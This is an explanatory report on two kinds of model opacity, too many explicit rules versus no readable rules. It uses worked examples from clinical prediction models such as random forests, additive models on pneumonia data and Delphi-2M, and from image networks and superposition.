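# Shallow and strict unexplainability: two ways a learned model can be opaque

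## What it means to say that a model cannot be explained

A machine-learning model is a computer program that calculates its answers using numbers that a training procedure, rather than a programmer, has set from examples. Hospitals and banks use such models to help sort people or images into categories, and people often complain that nobody can explain why a model put a particular case in a particular category. This complaint covers two different situations. In the first, which this report calls "shallow unexplainability", the model follows explicit rules, but there are too many of them, or they depend on one another too heavily, for a person to keep track. In the second, "strict unexplainability", there may be no rules to read off at all, only a way of sorting inputs that happens to work. Both names are descriptive labels rather than standard terms in the literature, which has several competing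 vocabularies.

### A model small enough to read

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose a hospital wants one that labels pneumonia patients high or low risk from their age and breathing rate. A programmer working with a doctor could write a rule by hand that labels patients high risk if they are over 65 and take more than 30 breaths a minute. A person chose each part of that program and can explain why the age cutoff is 65 and not 60.

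A learned classifier starts from a formula with gaps in it:

score = (w₁ × a) + (w₂ × r) + b

Here a is the patient's age, in decades above or below 60, and r is the breathing rate, in steps of five above or below 20 breaths a minute. The model outputs "high risk" when the score is above zero and "low risk" otherwise. Training sets w₁, w₂ and b, the model's parameters. One of the oldest training procedures, the perceptron rule, starts all three at zero and then goes through patients whose true category the hospital already knows. If the model labels a high-risk patient "low risk", the rule adds that patient's a to w₁, the patient's r to w₂, and 1 to b. If it labels a low-risk patient "high risk", the rule subtracts that patient's a, that patient's r and 1 instead.

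One training set has two patients, a high-risk 80-year-old who breathes 30 times a minute (a = 2, r = 2) and a low-risk 70-year-old who breathes 20 times a minute (a = 1, r = 0). The 80-year-old scores 0 at the start, which counts as low, so the parameters move to 2, 2 and 1. The 70-year-old then scores 3, which is wrongly high, so they move to 1, 2 and 0. On the next pass the 70-year-old still scores too high, at 1, and another subtraction moves the parameters to 0, 2 and −1. The model now labels both patients correctly, so training stops. It labels anyone who breathes more than 22.5 times a minute high risk, regardless of age. If a low-risk 40-year-old who breathes 30 times a minute replaces the 70-year-old, the same procedure ends at 4, 0 and 0, and the resulting model labels everyone over 60 high risk, whatever their breathing rate.

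The programmer wrote the formula and the procedure, and the examples determined the rule. Larger models work the same way but have more parameters to set from examples. Image and language networks can have billions. A neural network consists of many such formulas, called units, arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives, applies a simple further step, such as replacing a negative result with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of values inside the network for that input.

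What a model outputs, how it computes that output, and why the computation suits the task are separate questions. Shallow and strict unexplainability both concern the second. For the 80-year-old, the first version of the pneumonia model outputs "high risk" because it doubles r, subtracts 1 and gets 3, which is above zero. That fully answers the first two questions, but it doesn't establish whether breathing rate is a sound guide to danger in pneumonia, or whether two patients were enough to show that it is. Answering those questions takes medical knowledge and more data. Sullivan (2022) uses the term "link uncertainty" for the extent to which a model lacks empirical support and an adequate connection to the phenomenon it is about, and argues that this limits what people can learn about the world from a network more than the network's complexity or opacity does. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms,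 and the Subjects of Transparency*, likewise distinguishes failing to see how a model operates from failing to see what it represents, and points out that a person can overcome one without overcoming the other.

### Too many rules, or none to read

A model is shallowly unexplainable when its rules are explicit and someone could write them out, but they are too complicated for a person to follow. Imagine a clinical model in the form of a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions: is the patient over 70, is her systolic blood pressure under 90, does she have diabetes. If every path through the tree asks twenty questions, the tree has 2²⁰ endpoints, a little over a million. Each endpoint is a rule in domain terms, meaning the concepts and measurements that doctors already use, and any one of them is easy to read. Someone who gave each rule a minute, eight hours a day, would need about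 2,200 working days to get through them all, and would have forgotten the first thousand long before the end. *Towards Transparent Machine Learning* (2019), a position paper, distinguishes the legibility of a program from the ease of understanding it. The tree is perfectly legible and nobody understands it as a whole. (Rules can also defeat a reader by interacting, even when there are far fewer of them.)

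A model is strictly unexplainable when nobody could, even in principle, extract rules from it that describe how it sorts inputs into categories. The usual candidates are image classifiers. Such a network might receive a chest X-ray as a grid of 224 by 224 brightness values, or 50,176 numbers, none of which means anything to a radiologist on its own. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels. It does not require any internal value to correspond to "tumour edge" or any other term a radiologist would recognise. Researchers use the word "feature" for any property of the input that the network responds to, whether or not people have a name for that property.

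IBM's *Unexplainable output risk for AI*, a page of product documentation, describes researchers who confirmed that several models could predict patients' race from medical images with high accuracy. The researchers could not explain how the models did it. This second-hand summary shows that they had not found the rule, but not that there is none to find, so the case is only a candidate for strict unexplainability.

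The definition needs a narrow sense of "rule", meaning a condition that a person could check on the image itself, such as "the mass has an irregular edge", without running the network. Anyone who has the parameters can write out every multiplication the network performs, and if that list counted as a set of rules, no model would be strictly unexplainable. Whether any model is strictly unexplainable therefore depends on whether the narrow sense is fair and on what "in principle" can mean here.

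The two kinds of unexplainability differ in whether unlimited time would let a reader understand the model. With enough time, a reader could understand the million-rule tree. The same reader could carry out a network's arithmetic by hand and get every answer right but, if the network really is of the strict kind, still be unable to say what the pictures in one category have in common.

### Other things people mean by opacity

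People also call a model opaque for reasons unrelated to how it computes. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), gave three sources of opacity: a company or government may keep a model secret, the people affected may lack the technical training to read code, or the way a learning algorithm optimises over a great many variables may not match the way people reason. The first two can be set aside because disclosure and teaching would remove them. Shallow and strict unexplainability both fall under the third, since they are what might remain when a trained expert has full access to the model. People do confuse these causes. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a tool courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending is a black box in one sense of the phrase but, going by its documentation, not in another.

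The word "shallow" is also used in a different sense. Müller's *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses "shallow opacity" for cases where the people affected do not know what a system does, although its analysts may. His example is a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", even though the bank could find out the reasons if it wanted to. This sense is close to Burrell's secrecy and has nothing to do with complicated rules. The term also appears in the earlier conference version, *Deep opacity undermines data protection and explainable artificial intelligence* (2021).

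Müller has two further categories. In "standard" or black-box opacity, the analysts do not know what the system does either. Shallow and strict unexplainability would both have to fit in this category, but Müller's text is inconsistent on the point that separates them. In one passage this opacity limits what experts can know "even after research", and in another an expert analyst can overcome it. In "deep opacity", the analysts cannot possibly know what the system might do. Müller's argument for this category is about data, although the definition resembles strict unexplainability. Nobody can say what information future methods will extract from a dataset, or what it will reveal in combination with other datasets, so nobody can promise a patient that her records are anonymous, even if a readable flowchart replaces the network.

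Other writers have come closer to the distinction between having too many rules to read and having none. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers on explainable AI that machine-learning systems are opaque because they are internally complex and "sub-symbolic", meaning that their internal values do not each stand for a concept. Complexity corresponds roughly to the shallow kind of unexplainability and sub-symbolic processing to the strict kind, though the received view treats them as joint causes of a single property. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) has the nearest current wording, describing any system based on neural networks as opaque both "in practice" and "in principle". Taken literally, that is too broad, because the pneumonia formula, with its cut-off at zero, is a neural network with one unit that anyone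 can read.

The term "unexplainability" was in use by 2019, when *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* argued that the large literature on explainable AI dealt with the subject only implicitly. In *Towards Transparent Machine Learning*, the word means that for certain decisions no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible to humans. The million-rule tree, taken as a whole, fits that definition, since any summary short enough to grasp leaves something out. A strictly unexplainable image network would fit it too. The definition states well what the two kinds of unexplainability have in common, but it leaves out how they differ, which is in the reason no explanation can be both accurate and comprehensible.

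### Opaque to whom, and when

Most philosophical discussion of opacity goes back to *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). The paper is about scientific simulations, in which a computer calculates a prediction from a theory's equations through more steps than anyone can check. Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, some epistemically relevant element of the process (one that matters for knowing whether to accept the result). If E is the set of relevant elements and K(X, t) is the set of those X knows at t, the process is opaque to X at t whenever E is not a subset of K(X, t).

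This condition is weak, because X meets it by not knowing just one element of E. The pneumonia formula is opaque to a new doctor until someone shows her the three parameters. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know everything in E.

A model can be essentially opaque without being strictly unexplainable. Humphreys calls most simulations essentially opaque because their computations are so fast and complex that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand them. The number of rules alone can make a model opaque in this sense. If the clinical tree asked forty questions on each path instead of twenty, reading its rules at a minute apiece would take about two million years without a break. The tree would then be essentially opaque to every human being, but still only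 shallowly unexplainable, since each rule would remain in plain medical language. Greif likewise takes essential opacity to reflect real-world constraints that an agent has no realistic means of escaping, and not to be a fact about the process alone.

It is less clear how firm the impossibility is supposed to be. Humphreys allows that if mathematicians directly solved equations that now need a simulation, the link between model and application would no longer be opaque, even though human nature would not have changed. One can reply that the direct solution would be a different process, with fewer elements to know. But that reply depends largely on what counts as the same process, and the same question will arise for a network that someone rewrites in a simpler form.

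### What an explanation is for

The set E also depends on who is asking. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may consider a step in a proof essential to the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, base their account of explainability on this dependence. They treat an explanation as communication meant to give an audience understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. Mo can say that he understands his fridge when his purpose is keeping food fresh. When it breaks, his purpose becomes repair, and he says that he doesn't understand it. On their definition, a model is explainable by someone to an audience, in a given context, to the extent that the explainer can convey information that enables the audience to draw the inferences about the model that the purposes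 in that context require.

Nyrup and Robinson's main case is a model that uses brain scans and a few clinical details to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover within twelve months. It was 88 per cent accurate on outside data, and it correctly predicted recovery for seven of eight patients who regained consciousness although doctors had scored them below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support. The model's builders said that it had "good interpretability". For Nyrup and Robinson, that claim has no definite meaning unless it specifies to whom the model is interpretable and for what purpose. A family deciding about life support and an engineer moving the model to another hospital need to draw different inferences. Sometimes the audience does not need to know the model's inner workings at all. Nyrup and Robinson cite a sepsis project in which clinicians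 did not ask for the cause, since the treatment would be the same, but did want to know what data the model used and how its makers had validated it.

The million-rule tree is easy to explain to a patient who wants to know which facts put her in the high-risk group, because her path has only twenty questions, but it is hard to explain to a regulator who wants to know how the tree treats diabetics in general. Calling a model "unexplainable" therefore requires specifying an audience and a purpose. The demanding case, which makes the distinction between shallow and strict unexplainability worth drawing, is an expert with full access to the model who wants to know what rules it will use to sort new inputs.

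Such an expert also needs the explanation to be true of the model. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli reserves the term "real explanations" for those that are faithful to how a system computes its predictions, and calls an explanation interpretable if the person subject to the decision can understand it. An explanation can easily be interpretable without being faithful. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* points out that much work on explainable AI is post-hoc, meaning that researchers take a finished model and build a second, simpler one that mimics its results in a form people can follow. For the two patients in the pneumonia example, the explanation "high risk if over 75" matches both outputs of a model that gives age no weight. But for an 80-year-old who breathes 18 times a minute, the explanation predicts "high risk" and the model outputs "low risk".

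## Explicit rules that are too complicated: the case of clinical prediction

Medical records are already in medical terms, so a clinical model can become as hard to follow as the million-rule tree even though each part of it is readable.

A decision tree with three questions could estimate a pneumonia patient's chance of dying (the figures here are invented). The first question is whether the patient breathes more than 30 times a minute. If she does, the next is whether her diastolic blood pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a reading, is under 50. Her estimated risk is 40 per cent if it is and 20 per cent if it isn't. If she breathes more slowly, the next question is whether she is over 70, and her estimated risk is 12 per cent if she is and 3 per cent if she isn't. Each estimate is the share of training patients with the same answers who died. A doctor can memorise this tree and find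 fault with it within two minutes.

### From one tree to five hundred

A tree that sorts all patients into four groups is crude. A common remedy is the random forest, which averages the estimates of many trees. The training program grows each tree on a different random sample of the patients and picks each question from a random handful of the measurements. Because the trees differ, averaging partly cancels their individual mistakes.

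Suppose a forest has 500 trees, each ten questions deep. Each tree has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endpoints, or leaves, and each leaf is a rule with ten conditions, such as age over 67, sodium below 135 and no cancer. The whole forest therefore has up to 500 × 1,024 = 512,000 rules. To work out one patient's estimate by hand, someone has to follow her through all 500 trees. That takes up to 500 × 10 = 5,000 comparisons, or about 83 minutes at one comparison a second.

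So a person can trace any single result. A doctor who doubted one patient's score could check it by hand in a morning, and each step would be a plain statement about the patient. But reading the whole forest, at one minute per rule, would take more than four working years, and the number of rules is only one of the difficulties.

In a single tree, one leaf determines each patient's estimate, so the rule "Slow breathing and over 70: 12 per cent" accurately describes what the small tree does. In the forest, a leaf's figure is averaged with those from the other 499 trees. If a patient lands in a leaf marked 40 per cent in one tree, and the other trees average 5 per cent, the forest's estimate is 5.07 per cent, so the 40 per cent rule makes almost no difference. Even after reading all 512,000 rules, a reader who wanted to know how the forest treats people over 70 would have to work out which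 leaves they reach in every tree and how those leaves combine. The leaves they reach depend on everything else about them. For example, one tree may have an age cutoff of 67 that applies only to patients with low sodium, and another a cutoff of 72 that applies only to patients with cancer.

### How much a person can work through

A model is simulatable if a person can work through it from input to output in reasonable time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes transparency at three levels: simulatability for the entire model, decomposability for components such as single parameters, and algorithmic transparency for the training algorithm.

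The small tree is simulatable and decomposable. The forest is not simulatable in any useful sense, and whether it is decomposable depends on what one requires of a component. Each tree can be read by itself, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires that people can analyse the components independently, and a leaf whose effect depends on 499 other trees hardly meets that requirement. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) classes tree ensembles, which include forests, as opaque, along with neural networks.

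Researchers usually measure simulatability by giving people an input and checking whether they can reproduce the model's output within a reasonable time and margin of error, according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). No standard protocol exists. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a similar user study with decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Participants found trees the easiest to work through. They consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests that people struggle once a model needs more than about 100 operations. However, they did not see trees or regressions of that size, so the study can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its type.

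The forest needs fifty times that many operations. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) accepts that how simple a model must be depends on the user, but argues that human cognition is limited enough for this ambiguity to disappear after a few orders of magnitude. That seems right for the forest, since a reader might follow 50 comparisons or 300, depending on their patience, but won't keep 512,000 rules in mind.

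Being able to use a model is different from finding it convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. They then collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 participants on plausibility, meaning how readily people accept a rule as an explanation. They found no strong preference for short rules, and in two of the four subject areas people somewhat preferred longer ones. A hospital therefore can't judge whether its staff can follow a model by asking whether they find its rules persuasive.

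### Whether size is enough

Besides their size, neural networks have several properties that people blame for their opacity. They work with continuous values. They are nonlinear, so a change in an input can have a large effect in one range and none in another. They contain parameters with no assigned meaning. They also learn incrementally from small batches of examples, and the order of the examples can affect the result.

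A test from recent philosophy of science is meant to separate these possible causes of opacity. It starts with a model that everyone agrees is transparent, such as a small decision tree, and adds one property in the most natural way. If an expert who inspects the modified model can no longer say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, that property is sufficient for opacity about predictions.

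Most of the suspects pass. A tree with a cutoff at 38.5 degrees uses a continuous measurement and is no harder to read for it. Trees are nonlinear already, since in the small one the estimated risk jumps at 70 and is flat on either side, and people cope with the same sort of threshold in income tax. A tree can also contain a constructed quantity, such as body mass index in place of height and weight, without becoming mysterious. (Combinations that nobody has a name for are a harder case, and image networks may be full of them.)

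Size alone is enough to make a model's predictions opaque, as the million-rule tree shows, but it isn't enough to make the training opaque. Even in an enormous tree, each leaf holds the death rate of the training patients who reached it, and anyone with the data can recompute that rate. Incremental learning can make the training opaque even when the predictions are easy to follow. A network with only two parameters may be easy to use, but if no one recorded the order of the examples, nobody may be able to say how it got those two values.

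A large model is sometimes easy to explain because only a few of its parameters matter for a given patient, and an expert can pick those out. But some problems have no sparse solution, meaning that no small set of inputs determines the answer. Suppose a model adds up small contributions from the entries in a patient's record. If eight entries raise the score and four lower it, a doctor can keep track of all twelve. A much longer record might have 800 entries that raise the score and 400 that lower it, all of similar weight. A list of the top ten would then leave out nearly everything that determined the result.

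This argument shows that size is enough to make a model opaque, but not that size is the only thing that can. A bolder hypothesis is that no small model's predictions are opaque, and the support for it is that no counterexample is known. If this is true, it counts against strict unexplainability as a separate kind, because opacity would always be a matter of size.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts what happened and applies newer methods to one of the project's datasets.

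The project measured accuracy by AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural networks scored 0.86, well above logistic regression's 0.77. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues reuse, the networks led by only about 0.02. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

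Their reason came from a third method, a program that learned explicit rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This pattern was in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model trained on the outcomes can't distinguish a patient who was never in much danger from one whom doctors rescued. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had made them appear low-risk.

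The researchers inferred, rather than read from the networks, that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, since they had trained on the same kind of data. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without the asthmatic patients. But they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example that if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but as a single negative weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive.

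The asthma error therefore came from the treatment patterns in the data, not from the networks' unreadability, and every method picked it up or presumably did. Unreadability meant that nobody could inspect the networks for other errors of the same type. One can test a network by changing "asthma" from no to yes and watching the output, and it would be easy to do this for each of the 46 inputs in this dataset. But a dangerous pattern may depend on a combination of inputs, and 46 inputs make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples.

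In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, Caruana's group says it believes the old neural network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. No one noticed in the 1990s because the rule-learning program hadn't found those patterns. Nobody inspected the network to confirm this belief, but even if it is wrong, a readable model can reveal only the patterns it has learned itself.

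Whether the asthma rule is a mistake also depends on how the model is used. In slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for an insurer, who wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. It needs repair before anyone uses it to decide what care patients should get.

### Models that keep their terms apart

For their return to the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues used generalised additive models. These give each input a curve of its own and add up the results:

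score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

For example, x₁ might be age and x₂ breathing rate, and each f is a curve learned from the data. The constant β₀ is the starting point. The score is in log-odds, so 0 corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of dying and −2.2 to about 10 per cent, roughly the average in this dataset. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

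A reader can see the whole effect of an input on such a model's score in one picture, which isn't possible with the forest. In the pneumonia model, being 86 adds about 0.35 to the score, and a temperature above 41.5 degrees adds 1 or more. If the fever adds 1 and nothing else contributes, an 86-year-old patient's score is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of about 30 per cent. Without the fever it would be −1.85, or about 14 per cent. The fever adds the same amount to the score whatever the patient's age.

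That last property can make a purely additive model wrong, because some inputs interact. Caruana and colleagues also trained a version called GA²M, which allows a few terms for pairs of inputs and displays each pair as a heat map. The training procedure kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 terms, including the 46 for single inputs. One pair is age and cancer. Risk generally rises with age, but among patients with cancer the youngest have the highest risk, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones.

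The dataset has 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent died. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 of them and tested on the other 4,352. They also tried the methods on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving. Their AUC figures, with LogitBoost standing for a method that builds many small trees in sequence, are these:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
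|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA²M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On pneumonia, the model with readable terms beat both collections of trees by small margins. The comparison includes no neural network. If the old networks' lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression carried over, they would score around 0.86, close to GA²M. The table therefore shows that the unreadable trees were no more accurate than the readable model on these two problems, but not whether neural networks would be.

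In the curves, asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had missed. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the dataset contained no heart rates in that range, apparently because hospital staff had treated them as normal and entered zero. The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. The second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently, or might be an accident of the sample. Caruana and colleagues assume that models such as boosted trees contain similar jumps that nobody investigates because they are hidden.

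An expert can also delete or redraw a term. The training procedure shifts every curve to average zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't bias the predictions overall. But the curves describe the model rather than the disease, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of them as cause and effect. Adding or removing an input and retraining would change the curves for correlated inputs.

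The model becomes complicated again as the number of terms grows. The readmission data covers 195,901 training patients with 3,956 inputs each, and the resulting GA²M has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues show only the six terms that contributed most for each of three patients. For one of these patients, whose predicted chance of readmission was 93 per cent, all six were drugs, including several for chemotherapy, and a doctor would recognise a cancer patient who might not be responding to treatment. This is useful, but by their figures the six terms account for only about a third of the difference between this patient's score and the average. The rest comes from other terms, which fits the point about problems that have no sparse solution.

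Caruana and colleagues nevertheless call the model "surprisingly intelligible", with some justification. They point out that for any one patient the number of relevant terms is often under 100. Even reading all 4,456 graphs, at a minute each, would take a little over nine working days, and each graph would stay true whatever the others contained. The model as a whole is still shallowly unexplainable, because nobody could hold all of it in mind. But it is hard to understand only because it is long, whereas the forest is both long and entangled. An expert who wants to know how the additive model treats diabetes can look up the diabetes term and any pairs that include it, but the forest has no separate terms to look up.

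### A model trained on whole health records

Some newer clinical models have no terms or leaves to inspect. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. It is a modified version of GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Delphi-2M does the same with diagnoses. Its input is a list of events with the person's age at each, plus the person's sex, body mass, and indicators of smoking and drinking.

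The model represents each event as a list of 120 numbers learned in training. Twelve layers then combine each event's numbers with those of earlier events, and the last layer produces a daily rate for every disease and for death. Shmatko and colleagues treat the possible next events as competing. If λⱼ is the rate for disease j and Λ is the sum of all the rates, the chance that j comes next is λⱼ/Λ, and the average wait for the next event of any kind is 1/Λ days. If only two diseases were possible, with rates of 0.0002 and 0.0006 a day, the next event would be the second disease with probability 0.75, and the average wait for either disease would be 1,250 days. Shmatko and colleagues trained the model, which has 2.2 million parameters, on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research database of volunteers.

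Delphi-2M's average AUC was about 0.76 on participants held out of training, and fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. These figures compare people of the same sex and similar age, so the model can't score well just by predicting more illness in older people. On Danish records, without retraining, the average was 0.67, against 0.69 in a comparable British test. Delphi-2M did about as well as routine clinical scores for heart disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c.

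Shmatko and colleagues tried to explain the model in two ways. They projected the 120 numbers for each diagnosis onto a flat map, where related diseases mostly landed near one another, although the model was never given those relationships. They also used SHAP, a post-hoc method that hides parts of the input and records how the prediction changes. For one person, SHAP attributed a 19-fold increase in the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer to a series of earlier digestive diagnoses.

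The analysis also revealed a problem similar to the asthma one. UK Biobank combines hospital records, general practitioners' records and people's own reports, and not every source is available for every person. Delphi-2M learned the pattern of these gaps. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had some other hospital record. Part of this difference may be real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of it is an artefact of how the database was assembled. They also caution against treating the dependencies the model has learned as causes. Researchers can therefore catch this type of error without readable rules, at least when they know where each record came from and think to check.

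SHAP gives the influence of each input but doesn't give a rule. We can't tell from the 19-fold figure whether the model has something like a concept of chronic pancreatic disease, counts digestive diagnoses, or reacts to a recent burst of medical attention. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) describes this as a general gap in work on health-record models, where existing methods show "which inputs mattered" but not which concepts the model has learned. Looking at the internal numbers directly doesn't help much either, because single dimensions in the representations of large clinical models typically mix several unrelated medical concepts, according to *Glyph* (2026).

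Delphi-2M is therefore a candidate for strict unexplainability, even though doctors know the name of every input. It is only a candidate, like the models that predicted race from medical images, but it still differs greatly from the forest. A doctor can work through the forest by hand in 83 minutes and end up with a list of 5,000 statements about age, sodium and blood pressure. Running Delphi-2M by hand would take roughly 2.2 million multiplications for each event in a patient's history, or about 25 days at one a second. She would then have a predicted rate for each disease, but she would not know what any of the few million intermediate numbers stands for.

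## Learned categories without readable rules: the case of image recognition

Unlike Delphi-2M, whose inputs have names, an image network starts from brightness values. If any of its internal numbers corresponds to something a radiologist would recognise, the network must have learned that correspondence in training.

### From pixels to a label

Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks. In the first layer, each unit computes a weighted sum over a small square of pixels. Suppose the square is three pixels by three, and the weights are −1 for the left column, 0 for the middle one and 1 for the right. If the left pixels have a brightness of 50 and the right ones 200, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 50 = 450. If all the pixels are equally bright, the sum is zero. If the left and right brightnesses are swapped, the sum is −450, which the network replaces with zero. The unit therefore responds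 to vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. The network applies the same nine weights at every position in the image, which produces a grid of numbers with high values along such edges. A first layer may have dozens of these sets of weights, each producing its own grid.

The next layer applies the same type of formula to these grids instead of the pixels. It might combine a vertical edge with a horizontal one beside it and so respond to corners. Many such layers reduce the picture to a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers. The last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each category, and the category with the highest sum becomes the label. This step has the same form as the pneumonia score. If the 2,000 numbers had names like "irregular edge", a doctor could read the step like a very long logistic regression.

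The edge unit has a clear meaning only because a person chose its weights for the example. In a real network, training determines the weights. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) describe the usual procedure in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. It resembles the perceptron rule, except that the parameters start at random values and change slightly after every image to reduce the error on that image. The error depends only on the prediction and the label, so no part of the procedure checks whether an internal value means anything.

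For example, imagine two networks that judge whether a mass in an X-ray is malignant. In network A, one unit's value, u, measures how irregular the edge of the mass is, and another's, v, measures how bright the mass is. The score is u + v − 5. In network B, the two units have the values p = 2u + v and q = u + 2v, and the score is (p + q)/3 − 5. If u is 4 and v is 2, network A's score is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1. In network B, p is 10 and q is 8, so the score is 18/3 − 5, which is also 1. The two networks agree on every X-ray, so they have the same training error. A radiologist would recognize the two quantities in network A, but in network B she would find two blends of them, and endlessly many other blends would work equally well.

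A label also doesn't specify which property of the image it refers to. Demichelis (2026), in *What Don’t You Understand?*, compares this to a puzzle from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" in an unknown language as a rabbit runs past, and can't tell whether the word means a rabbit, part of a rabbit, or something else that is present whenever a rabbit is. Similarly, an X-ray labelled "tumour" shows a tumour, its edge, and the tissue around it, and a model can reduce its training error by using any property that reliably accompanies the label.

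### Storing three features in two units

In network B, the irregularity of the edge affects both units, and each unit responds to both features. Researchers call this a distributed representation. It is a mild case, because anyone who knows how B blends the features can undo the blend by computing u = (2p − q)/3, which is (20 − 8)/3 = 4 in the example. Reading the units becomes harder when a network represents more features than it has units.

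Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain how this is possible. Their explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs from its parameters and internal values. Researchers in the field often assume that each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers with one entry per unit. A layer's values are then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the input. With three features this is, apart from a constant:

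h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃

Suppose there are only two units and the features are fur, a wheel and leaves. Their directions could be f₁ = (1, 0) for fur, f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for a wheel and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for leaves, which on paper point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching entry in the feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero. For a picture that contains only fur, the reading for "wheel" is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes zero, as it should. These are the values for several pictures, rounded, with every feature that is present at strength 1:

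| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for fur | Reading for wheel | Reading for leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and wheel | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme is exact when one feature is present. It halves the readings when there are two, and it gives the same readings for a picture with all three as for a picture with none. A network loses little from these errors if the features rarely occur together. Gorton and Lewis call such storage superposition and note that a layer may be able to represent far more features than it has units, as long as each feature is absent from most inputs.

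Someone who inspected unit 1 alone could not reliably tell what a picture contained. A value of −0.5 could mean a wheel or leaves, and 0.5 could mean faint fur, fur with a wheel, or fur with leaves. But someone who knew the three directions could read most pictures correctly from the values of the two units. A network can therefore be readable even when its individual units are not. In a real network, though, nobody starts with a list of the directions or knows in advance how many there are.

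### Whether undefined values are enough

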